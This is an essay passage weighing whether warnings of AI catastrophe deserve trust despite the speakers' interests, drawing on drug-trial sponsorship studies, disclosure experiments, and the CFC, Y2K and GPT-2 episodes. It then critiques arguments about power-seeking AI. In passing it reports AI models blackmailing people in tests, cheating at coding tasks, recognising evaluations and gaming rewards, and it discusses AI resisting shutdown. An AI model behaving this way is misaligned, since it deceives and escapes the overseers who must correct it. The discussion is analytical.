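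Hubinger, by contrast, kept his job at Anthropic after saying something worse about his employer. Amuse on X agrees with the investor Chamath Palihapitiya that Anthropic can't disavow him because a substantial faction of its staff shares his view. If so, the fear inside Anthropic is real, but researchers there risk fairly little by expressing it and may even improve their standing.

### Why sincere people can be wrong

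Suppose 1,000 students finish a course on AI, and 100 of them already fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Half of those 100 go to work on AI safety, as do 5% of the other 900. That makes 95 new safety researchers, 50 who already feared a catastrophe and 45 who didn't. Before any of them has run an experiment, 53% of the group fears a catastrophe, compared with 10% of the class.

This self-selection somewhat weakens Alexander's historical argument. Amodei's worries in 2013 can't have come from Anthropic's profits, but nothing like Claude existed then for him to study either. Someone who feared AI before there was much evidence, and then worked on it for a decade, may be reporting either what he found or what he expected to find.

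Warnings from people who changed their minds are stronger evidence. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers building the technology and became alarmed late, so early fear didn't draw them into the field. But the resignations the public hears about are also a selected sample, because reporters are more likely to cover a researcher who leaves a lab out of fear than one who leaves out of boredom.

Donors also influence who warns about AI, because they can pay worried people to work on the problem full time. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that it backs "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognize. Its grants don't make anyone insincere, but they let a researcher who fears AI make a living from studying the danger, while one who finds it far-fetched will probably do something else.

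Friends also influence what people believe. Axios describes a typical Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day, then spends nights and weekends with similar people discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. In a group like that, anyone who isn't afraid has to explain why. The same employee also sees new models weeks before the public does, and early data on future ones months ahead. The group's opinion is hard for outsiders to interpret because its members have better information than other people but also spend most of their time agreeing with each other.

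The pressure inside these circles doesn't always favor alarm. In *What just happened?*, someone from the AI safety community complains that its members hardly ever criticized AI companies until recently, and almost never called out people who misused arguments about how to make advanced AI go well. If that is right, the community made it awkward to say that a friend shouldn't be building AI, even though it was easy to say that AI was dangerous.

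To justify a company like Anthropic, a founder needs to believe that advanced AI is very dangerous and that the world is safer if his company is among those building it. Amodei's old statements show that he held the first belief long before he had a company. They don't show this for the second, the one that lets him keep the company. Coxon, who saw something like this from inside, told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it helped justify pushing ahead.

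### Calm people with companies

Reassurers can be sincere and biased in the same way. LeCun dismissed fears of extinction while he was at Meta, so the view didn't originate with his new company, though it also suited Meta's interests. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer critics who tell them their work will destroy the world. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, the company they founded. They presumably believe what they wrote, but people who agreed with those critics would have been much less likely to start the company, and a founder who was later persuaded would have to consider closing it.

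Some people on the industry's side may not care whether what they say is true. Marketing agencies acting for Build American AI, a group linked to an AI industry campaign fund, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Obsolete reports that one of the people approached was a journalist, who wrote about it. An influencer who takes such a deal might agree with the message, but the video isn't evidence that they do.

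Sacrifices that show sincerity are harder to find among reassurers, but that doesn't make them less sincere. Someone who decides that AI is safe has no reason to resign from an AI lab. The nearest equivalent would be a researcher at an AI safety charity who concluded that the danger was exaggerated and gave up a salary and a circle of friends as a result. That person would be a valuable witness, but would probably get a tiny fraction of the attention that Coxon got. Counting resignations will therefore make warners look more committed than reassurers whether or not AI is dangerous.

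### "Sincerity is not the test"

The newsletter Amuse on X supports Sacks but grants that many of the researchers who warn are probably sincere. It says "sincerity is not the test", meaning that sincere people can still want too much power. Their sincerity also doesn't show whether their warnings are correct.

Whether the people who warn are sincere matters only to the accusation that they are lying. That accusation fits the evidence badly for Amodei, Hubinger and Kokotajlo, and also for Coxon, regardless of how he handled publicity. The evidence can't rule out that some company heads have lied on some occasions, and Altman's record leaves the most room for doubt. But one of them lying wouldn't explain why so many people with nothing to sell are worried.

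A better version of the distrust objection is that people with these histories, friends and jobs would probably fear AI even if it were safe, so their fear is only weak evidence of danger. This applies premise 2 of the original objection to people instead of arguments. It does not assume that anyone is lying, so the record of early statements and forfeited shares does not refute it. It is weaker against Hinton than against someone who was afraid of AI at 20 and has worked among people with the same fear ever since.

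The objection also has less force against some claims than others. Coxon says that models knowing they are being tested is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Bias could lead him to overstate how often this happens, but it is unlikely to have made him imagine it altogether, and other people can run the tests. Hubinger's 10% is a judgment, and his background could have raised it a lot without his noticing. The claim that a dangerous technology is safest in the speaker's own hands deserves the most suspicion, however much the speaker gave up to say it.

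## How far interests have distorted claims in other fields

A listener who knows that a speaker's job or shares could have shaped his judgment still needs to know how far to discount it. Measuring the distortion requires comparing claims from people with a stake in the answer with claims about the same things from people without one. Medicine offers the best comparison, because drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products, and researchers usually disclose who paid when they publish the results.

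### Trials that the manufacturer paid for

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. It was published by Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence. The 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

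Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

The usual signs of a badly run trial did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomly assigning patients to treatments or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The results table in a sponsored trial is therefore more trustworthy than its conclusions.

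The figure of 1.27 compares sponsored studies with independent ones, so it isn't a likelihood ratio, which would compare drugs that work with drugs that don't. The likelihood ratio it implies depends on which drugs get the extra favorable results. Suppose independent researchers test 1,000 drugs, half of which work, and get favorable results for 350 of the 500 good drugs and 50 of the 500 useless ones. A favorable result is then seven times as likely for a good drug, and it should raise a doctor's estimate that a drug works from 50% to 88%.

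If manufacturers sponsored the trials of the same 1,000 drugs, 508 would get favorable results instead of 400, an increase of 27%. If all 108 extra results went to useless drugs, the likelihood ratio would fall from 7 to 2.2, and a favorable result should raise the doctor's estimate only from 50% to 69%. If good and useless drugs shared the extra results in proportion, the ratio would still be 7. Cochrane's figures don't show which is closer to the truth, but in both cases a favorable result from a sponsored trial is still evidence that the drug works.

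Part of the gap could be innocent, since companies may fund drugs that they have good reason to believe in. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, according to Drug Discovery News. Oostrom found that an important cause was publication bias, in which disappointing trials were less likely to be published. Oostrom thinks that pre-registration, which requires researchers to announce a trial before they run it, may solve the problem.

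The size of the distortion also depends on how much freedom the researchers have. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, combined medical reviews from 1998 to 2023 and found that sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely to report significant results that helped the sponsor. The difference was much smaller in randomized trials. In observational studies, where researchers have more choice about which patients to compare and what to adjust for, sponsorship multiplied the odds of a favorable result by 22.4, enough to turn a 50% chance into 96%.

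A forecast of AI catastrophe depends even more on judgment than an observational study does. The mild discount that suits a randomized trial may be about right for a company's measurements of its model's hacking ability, but it is probably too small for Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate or Jensen Huang's reassurance.

A high rate of favorable results doesn't prove bias by itself. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product. Companies may have tested mostly good drugs, or their trials may favor the product whether or not it works. Highly cited trials are also unrepresentative, since doctors have less reason to cite a trial of a drug that failed.

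### How much listeners discount

Barrios and colleagues also asked economists and members of the American public how much they trusted research findings, then told them about a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. After adjusting for readers' existing expectation that some papers have conflicts, the researchers estimated that people value a paper with a conflict 61% as much as an identical paper without one.

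The amount of money made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and $1 million reduced it by 44%. Control over the evidence could matter more. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company gave up that right. If these readers are right, the evaluator's fee matters less in judging a safety test of an AI model than whether the AI company can change the report.

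The economists were more forgiving of colleagues in their own specialty. Specialists in industrial organization, who study competition between firms, lost less trust than financial economists did when an expert witness in an antitrust case wrote about antitrust, but more when a financial consultant wrote about a trading strategy. AI researchers may be similarly forgiving of other AI researchers, whichever side they take.

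Listeners should react differently to someone who argues against his own interest, like a mechanic whose advice loses him a sale. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this with arguments about how much power courts and prosecutors should have. A criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for less power, which would have helped him, but about as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for more.

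*The Force of the Argument Source* (Herne, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which people who argue against their own interest persuade better than people who argue for it, but not reliably better than neutral speakers. In the paper's own experiment, people rated political arguments lower, and the speaker less credible, when he argued against his own interest than when he was neutral. The researchers suggest that people may doubt such a speaker's motives. David Sacks similarly doubted Dario Amodei's motives when Amodei asked for limits on his own company.

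### Advice about a jar of coins

People may say they distrust a conflicted adviser and still follow the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when advisers have to admit their conflicts. Some students guessed the value of coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, who had examined the jar closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. The jars held $18.16 on average.

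| | Adviser wants accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made the advisers exaggerate more, raising their average advice by $4. They may have felt free to exaggerate because they had warned the listeners, or they may have been making up for the discount they expected. The gap between the advice and the listener's guess grew by only about $2.50, an increase that could have been chance. The average guess was almost exactly right, because most people underestimate the value of coins in a jar and the inflated advice offset that error. But individual guesses were further off than when the conflict was hidden.

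Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports a second experiment that used local house prices to avoid the problem with coins. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,000.

Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019, and disclosure again made the advice more biased. FORRT's catalog of replications lists the result as a success in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, though Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners discount the advice more. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, let listeners rate their advisers and choose between them. The advisers were systematically biased only when the experimenters disclosed their conflict of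 interest. By contrast, Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure looks helpful mainly in experiments where listeners can tell that an adviser has lied. They say it helps less when an adviser can choose from a wide range of plausible answers, as forecasters of AI catastrophe can. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, and readers surveyed by Barrios and colleagues would value a paper 13% less if its author had that kind of interest.

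A number may influence people even after a blunt warning that its source is biased. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. So someone who hears a 10% chance of catastrophe and discounts it may still end up closer to 10% than if he had never heard the figure, and someone who first hears one in a million may likewise stay too close to that.

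### DuPont changes sides

Experiments can show how interests affect advice about coins and houses, but nobody has a complete list of public warnings from interested parties that records which came true. Famous cases can show what an outsider was able to check at the time, but not how often such warnings come true, because anyone can choose cases that make the rate look high or low.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed the evidence for years. It began to support international limits in 1986, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

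DuPont was also developing substitutes, which would sell much better once cheap CFCs were off the market. Some opponents of a ban concluded that the scare was good for business. DuPont did stand to gain, as bootleggers did from Sunday closing laws, but the danger was real. In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, instruments on a research plane measured high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was low.

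DuPont had a reason to deny the danger of CFCs while it profited from them, and a reason to accept it once it could sell substitutes. An outsider could have ignored the company both times and followed the measurements instead. He might have been unsure in the early 1980s, when official estimates of the likely ozone loss were falling, but by 1988 he would have had little reason to doubt that CFCs were doing harm.

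### A quiet New Year

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Predictions ranged from wrong bills and lost records to the failure of banks and power grids. Consultants and software companies made a lot of money from repairs. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

January 1, 2000, passed with few serious failures, but the Y2K bug was real. A computer error in mothers' ages led a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, to give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It remains hard to judge how much worse things would have been without the repairs.

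A disaster that people prevent looks much like a false alarm. Suppose a quiet New Year in 2000 was 90% likely if the Y2K bug was dangerous but the repairs worked, and 99% likely if the bug was never dangerous. The quiet New Year was then only 1.1 times as likely with a harmless bug as with a dangerous one that was repaired, so it is hardly any evidence against the people who gave the warnings.

Italy and South Korea spent far less than the United States on fixing the Y2K bug, but they also had few serious problems. This suggests that the worst predictions were exaggerated and that some of the spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, because countries that started late could use software that others had already fixed, and some depended less on computers.

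In 1998 a company that distrusted its Y2K consultant could set the clock on a test computer to just before midnight on December 31, 1999, and see whether its payroll program failed. Nobody had a comparable test for whether thousands of small failures would combine to bring down a country's power supply. The consultants' financial interest was therefore little reason to doubt a failed payroll test, but a much stronger reason to doubt a prediction of general collapse.

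### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI gained a lot of publicity. It set up a for-profit arm the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that "nothing happened" except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building. The episode is better evidence of a false alarm than the quiet New Year is, because people eventually got the model OpenAI had withheld. The delay may have given others time to prepare, but there is little sign that it prevented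 a disaster. OpenAI's claim was also more modest than the headlines, since it said only that people might misuse GPT-2. Much stronger models have since helped people write spam and propaganda, so OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but too worried about this model.

Outsiders could check some of this at the time. OpenAI immediately published a much smaller version, along with samples from the full one, and stated how many attempts some of the samples had taken. Its best-known sample, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, took ten tries, so readers could allow for the selection. In August two graduate students built and released their own version of the full model, using about $50,000 of computing. From then on, outsiders could test how dangerous such a model was without waiting for OpenAI.

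Olson uses GPT-2 as a precedent for doubting Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model, though she calls the evidence about Mythos unsettling. The precedent is a reason to be more skeptical when a company says its own model is too dangerous to release. But it tells us little about whether Mythos found a particular flaw in an operating system, because the engineers who maintain that system can check the claim.

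## Arguments that could justify anything

Nobody can yet check whether a future AI system will escape human control, so warnings about that depend mostly on arguments. Critics complain that these arguments would lead to the same conclusion whatever the facts were. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, for example, dismisses one book-length warning as "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

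Suppose a marketing manager asks for a bigger budget every year. When sales rise, he says advertising works and the company should buy more, and when they fall, he says the company isn't advertising enough. He may be right, but his boss learns nothing from his reasons, because the manager would have asked for more money either way.

An argument can be clever, long and unwelcome and still depend on the facts. For example, an engineer might hand the mayor a 60-page calculation showing that a bridge has to close. The mayor can't follow it and hates the conclusion, but the same calculation would show that the bridge is safe if the steel were two centimeters thicker. Readers can test other arguments the same way, by supposing different facts and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

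### Galaxy brain resistance

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called this property "galaxy brain resistance" in a November 2025 essay of the same name. It means how hard it is to abuse a style of thinking to argue for something you had already decided on for other reasons. "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so clever that it has become foolish. The bridge calculation has a lot of this resistance, while the marketing manager's reasoning has almost none.

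Buterin lists several styles of argument that can justify almost anything. One is inevitability, as when a developer says that somebody will build powerful AI whatever he does, so he may as well build it himself. The same reasoning would excuse selling weapons to a warlord. It also weakens the developer's case, because if his work makes no difference, it won't bring the benefits of AI any sooner either.

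Appeals to vague long-term benefits can excuse almost any harm today, because nobody can check the benefits for decades. People who warn about AI can abuse this kind of argument too, by citing quadrillions of future lives.

Buterin also distrusts people who gather power to do good. A founder might say that he has to win the AI race to make AI safe. Until he wins, he will raise money, hire researchers and train bigger models whether he means well or is merely ambitious, so outsiders can't tell which from these actions. The argument for working "from within" has a similar weakness. A safety researcher at an AI company can credit his own influence when the company behaves well, and say that it needs him more than ever when it behaves badly.

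Several of these arguments are excuses for building AI rather than reasons to fear it. Buterin takes the danger seriously and advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company speeding up the most advanced autonomous AI. His essay therefore casts more doubt on Anthropic's decision to build AI than on its claim that AI is dangerous.

He recommends following firm rules that no clever argument can override, and avoiding incentives that would distort one's thinking. A charity treasurer who never gambles with donations can reject a plan to double the money over a weekend without finding its flaw. But she can't learn from her rule whether the plan would have worked, and in the same way someone can refuse to do anything drastic about AI while still thinking that a catastrophe is 10% likely. Avoiding bad incentives also has a drawback, since a researcher who won't work for an AI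 company won't see its unreleased models.

### Four steps to a catastrophe

The main argument for AI catastrophe is that AI systems will become far more capable than people, acquire goals nobody intended, and resist correction, and that people will fail to stop them. Evidence can bear on each of these steps, but some people state them in a way that no evidence could count against.

The claim about capability is the easiest to get wrong, because progress could stall. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks like scientific research or military strategy. But a safe world could also contain such systems, and Bram Cohen's AI utopia presumably requires them. Proof that AI is becoming very capable should therefore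 raise fears only modestly. Carlsmith put the overall chance of catastrophe at about 5%, and raising his 65% to 100% would increase that to about 8%.

The claim about unintended goals has a weak version that is true in almost any world. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have an unintended goal. In one real example that is nearly as harmless, a simulated agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. The argument needs a much stronger claim, that a system would care about something so much, or about people so little, that it would accept the permanent loss of human control. Proving the weak version does not establish the strong one. Thorstad says that no existing example comes close to showing a system with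 goals that extreme.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained with methods like today's will develop alien preferences and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They cite as evidence cases of models blackmailing people in tests, cheating at programming tasks and encouraging users' delusions. But they say that friendly behavior is little evidence of friendly goals, because companies train the models until they sound friendly.

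Barnett and colleagues object that one could say the same of anyone. People could have many motives for sharing cookies, and a coworker who brings homemade ones to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence the plot is implausible. They also say that the two authors didn't foresee how easy it would be to make language models behave well, and afterwards claimed that their theory had always allowed for it.

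Whether this criticism is fair depends on how surprising the bad behavior was. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems have dangerous goals, and that tests would turn up something alarming 80% of the time if they do and 40% of the time if they don't. An alarming result should raise his estimate to 33%, and a clean result should lower it to 8%. If he raises his estimate after an alarming result but doesn't lower it after a clean one, he is reasoning like the marketing manager.

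Passing a safety test can be weak evidence that an AI system is safe. If 95% of dangerous systems and 99% of safe ones would pass, a pass lowers a 20% estimate that a system is dangerous only to 19%, while a failure raises it to 56%. Yudkowsky and Soares could take this view, but they would then have to predict, before seeing the results, that failures will be rare.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has come closer to doing this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, he revisited odds he had given in early 2024. He had put a 5–10% chance on catastrophe arising just from training ever larger models to predict text. The models grew much larger without this happening, so he cut the figure to 1–5%. He remained most worried about training systems to pursue goals over long periods, such as running a business for profit, which he had given a 20–25% chance of leading to catastrophe.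 He said developers had not yet done much of this kind of training.

A skeptic may notice that Hubinger lowered the smallest of his three estimates but says the real test of the largest hasn't come yet. He does specify the test, though, and he wants researchers to study the problem in advance by deliberately creating models that have it. If those attempts kept producing honest models, he would have a reason to lower the largest estimate too.

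### Most possible villains

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to resist correction is that power helps with almost any goal, and a switched-off system can't achieve anything. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the argument, people who warn of catastrophe have to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would ignore everything else.

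Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make part of the argument mathematical in 2021. They shuffled the values an agent assigns to possible outcomes, so that one it used to dislike might become its favorite. In their model, most shuffles make the agent want to keep its options open, and so to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad applies the same method to a decent man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He likes only the first option. If his values were shuffled at random, he would prefer one of the crimes three times in four. With 99 crimes on the list, he would prefer a crime 99 times in 100, but lengthening the list doesn't make the actual man any more likely to commit one.

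He also shows how to reverse the result about shutdown by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts different sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents now prefer to enter the network. So the conclusion depends on how someone models the possible outcomes, and this part of the case for AI risk could justify almost anything.

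The mathematics is sound, but it leaves out which values training produces. Carlsmith makes a better case by starting with that question. Developers pick systems that do well on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals. This claim could have been false, and it could become false if researchers learned to read a system's goals reliably.

Thorstad's own reassurance has a similar weakness. He told the model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is a good answer to the old worry that a machine would take its instructions too literally, but it is a poor guide to what a more capable system would do, because a system with bad intentions would give the same answer.

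### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will fail to stop a superintelligent AI because they get only one try. Engineers can test their ideas on weaker AI, but those ideas then have to work the first time on a much stronger AI that could kill everyone. If this is right, past successes at controlling AI are weak evidence against the prediction, because they all came before AI was that strong.

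Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range, where people can find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes. That is reasonable if AI improves gradually, though in all their examples, plenty of people survived the failures and could learn from them.

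Carlsmith states the step so that events could contradict it. He expects smaller failures first, and asks whether power-seeking AI systems will do over $1 trillion of damage and, if so, whether people will still manage to contain them. If people kept catching such systems early, he would have a reason to worry less.

Critics often complain that nobody explains in detail how AI would kill everyone. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) gives three reasons to expect this vagueness. A convincing account would be a set of instructions for ending the world, so a responsible person wouldn't publish it. If people believed the account, they would probably act to prevent what it describes. And any method that a human can describe in full doesn't require a superhuman intelligence. But Nielsen adds that all of this would hold even if the fear were "total baloney".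 The vagueness is therefore no evidence against the danger, but having a good reason for it doesn't make a vague story more convincing.

### Six steps at 80%

An argument can be implausible as a whole even if every step is plausible. If six independent steps each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. At 50% each, it is less than 2%. A listener who accepts each step because it sounds plausible can easily end up believing something that is probably false.

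Carlsmith did this multiplication for his own argument, giving each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
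| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he said that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump would have had less than a 2% chance, but he won.

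The most important mistake is forgetting how much each success should raise the estimated chance of the next. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 40% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is 67.5%. Using that figure for all six stages gives a 9% chance of surviving them all, but the real chance is 37%, because a candidate who survives the early stages is probably strong. Similarly, if AI turned out to be hard to control in small ways, that would be a reason to expect trouble with the later steps.

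Yudkowsky also warns that a chain of steps leaves out other routes to the same result, and that people rarely give a step a probability near 0% or 100%. A skeptic who wants a low probability can therefore get one by listing more steps.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends estimating a probability by splitting it into steps. He had used this method to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people's bodies in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky had called the estimate a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that he did make each probability depend on the earlier steps, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He adds that businesses routinely estimate this way how many visitors will become customers, and do better than by guessing the total. But he admits that his first attempt had so many catch-all categories that "other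 reasons" alone had a 75% chance of ruining the plan.

The trick works just as well for making disaster look likely. Someone warning of disaster can list six safeguards that all have to hold, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that disaster is 74% likely. A writer can push the estimate up or down by choosing whether to list the conditions for safety or the conditions for disaster.

One safeguard is to split the same claim in different ways and see whether the answer changes. When Carlsmith cut his six steps to three, he still got about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the six. Changing the individual probabilities made far more difference, since his low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates a risk of about 1.6% and argues that averages mislead when the steps are this uncertain. If there is a 75% chance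 that the true risk is 1% and a 25% chance that it is 30%, the average is about 8%, although the true risk is probably only 1%. But someone deciding how much to spend on protection would still need the average.

### Who has been looking

A persuasive argument is weaker evidence if a lot of people were trying to find one. Suppose each person who looks for a persuasive argument has a 10% chance of finding one if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false. If ten people look, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, so a persuasive argument is nearly 7 times as likely to turn up for a true claim. If 500 people look, somebody is almost certain to succeed either way, so the argument is almost no evidence that the claim is true.

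The number of good arguments would still be informative, because those 500 people would find about 50 for a true claim but only about five for a false one. Like someone listening to Yudkowsky's clever arguer, a listener needs to know how large a pool the arguments came from. But here no single speaker has to be selective, since each of the 500 can honestly report what he found.

Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that he is too. Worried people have had years to look for arguments that AI is dangerous. AI companies and their investors have the money and the incentive to look for reassuring arguments. Nobody knows how many people have searched on each side or how hard, so it would be wrong to discount only the arguments for danger.

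Ben Garfinkel describes a different kind of selection in a forum post, in which the worries that survive are the ones nobody knows how to check. People might reasonably give many new dangers about a 10% chance of being disastrous when they first hear of them. If they could study each danger properly, they would end up less worried in about 90% of cases. They can study climate change with tested models and historical data, but for AI they have mostly loose analogies and current systems that are unlike future ones.

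This could explain much of the fear of AI even if there is no real danger, but Garfinkel doesn't think it makes the fear irrational. If a 10% estimate of the risk has a 90% chance of falling to almost nothing and a 10% chance of rising to near-certainty, it should stay at 10% until someone finds out which. He also notices that some people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as though they had started near 50% and needed a reason to lower their estimate. He is among those who start low and need a reason to raise it.

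### "Past technology panics were wrong"

Reassuring arguments have to pass the same test. People could say that earlier panics about technology came to nothing whether or not AI is dangerous, because the earlier panics would be the same in both cases. Nobody could cite a technology that killed everyone, either, because there would be no survivors. The record can still help set a prior, if someone counts the cases fairly.

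Nielsen grew up worrying about the ozone hole, acid rain, overpopulation and nuclear war, and later noticed that many of the worst predictions hadn't come true. He concluded that pessimists often confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". This counts in favor of optimism about AI. But an international treaty largely dealt with the ozone hole, and birth control, city life and better farming helped slow population growth and feed more people. He thinks the world only just escaped a large nuclear war.

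Suppose a fair list of 20 technology scares contained 12 false alarms, six dangers that people averted, and two disasters. Eight of the 20 scares were about real dangers, and if everyone had ignored the warnings, there would have been eight disasters instead of two. Someone who counts the six averted dangers as false alarms will say that the warnings were wrong 90% of the time.

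## Refusing arguments one cannot rebut

Few people have time to work out whether an argument about AI would lead to the same conclusion even if AI were safe, but they can still decide how much to let any argument sway them. Scott Alexander defended a severe answer in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019. A friend had complained that people don't believe conclusions even after hearing a valid argument for them. Alexander agreed at first, but later realized it would be a terrible idea if they did. He thinks he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, whichever side he took, and he knows that some experts could do the same to him.

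### Velikovsky and his rivals

When he was young, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of the history of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had been so dumb. Then he read the replies to those rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He went back and forth like this for several more rounds.

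He escaped by reading other cranks. Some were almost as clever as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization and a meteor strike. Alexander concluded that he was simply gullible about ancient history. His argument has four steps:

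1. In some fields, skilled people can make a false claim sound as convincing as a true one.
2. Alexander can't tell the two apart in those fields without decades of study.
3. So the fact that an argument convinces him is no evidence that its conclusion is true.
4. So he should ignore it and go on believing the archaeology professors.

The rival cranks are good evidence for the first two steps, and the third follows from them. Alexander calls ignoring such arguments "the correct Bayesian action", but Bayesian reasoning only supports keeping the belief he already had. The claim that he should have started with the professors' view is about who is reliable, and it needs separate support. He also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the person arguing with him is right, which goes further than his premises allow. If he gave Velikovsky a 2% chance of being right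 before reading the book, he should still give him that chance afterward.

Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He recommends a much broader version to other people, since politicians, crooked businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could otherwise talk them into anything. He thinks acting on an idea just because the argument for it seems sound is a mistake for 99% of people, 99% of the time. He contrasts the clever engineer who hears a good argument for terrorism and becomes a terrorist with doctors, who ignore exciting new studies until many others have confirmed them.

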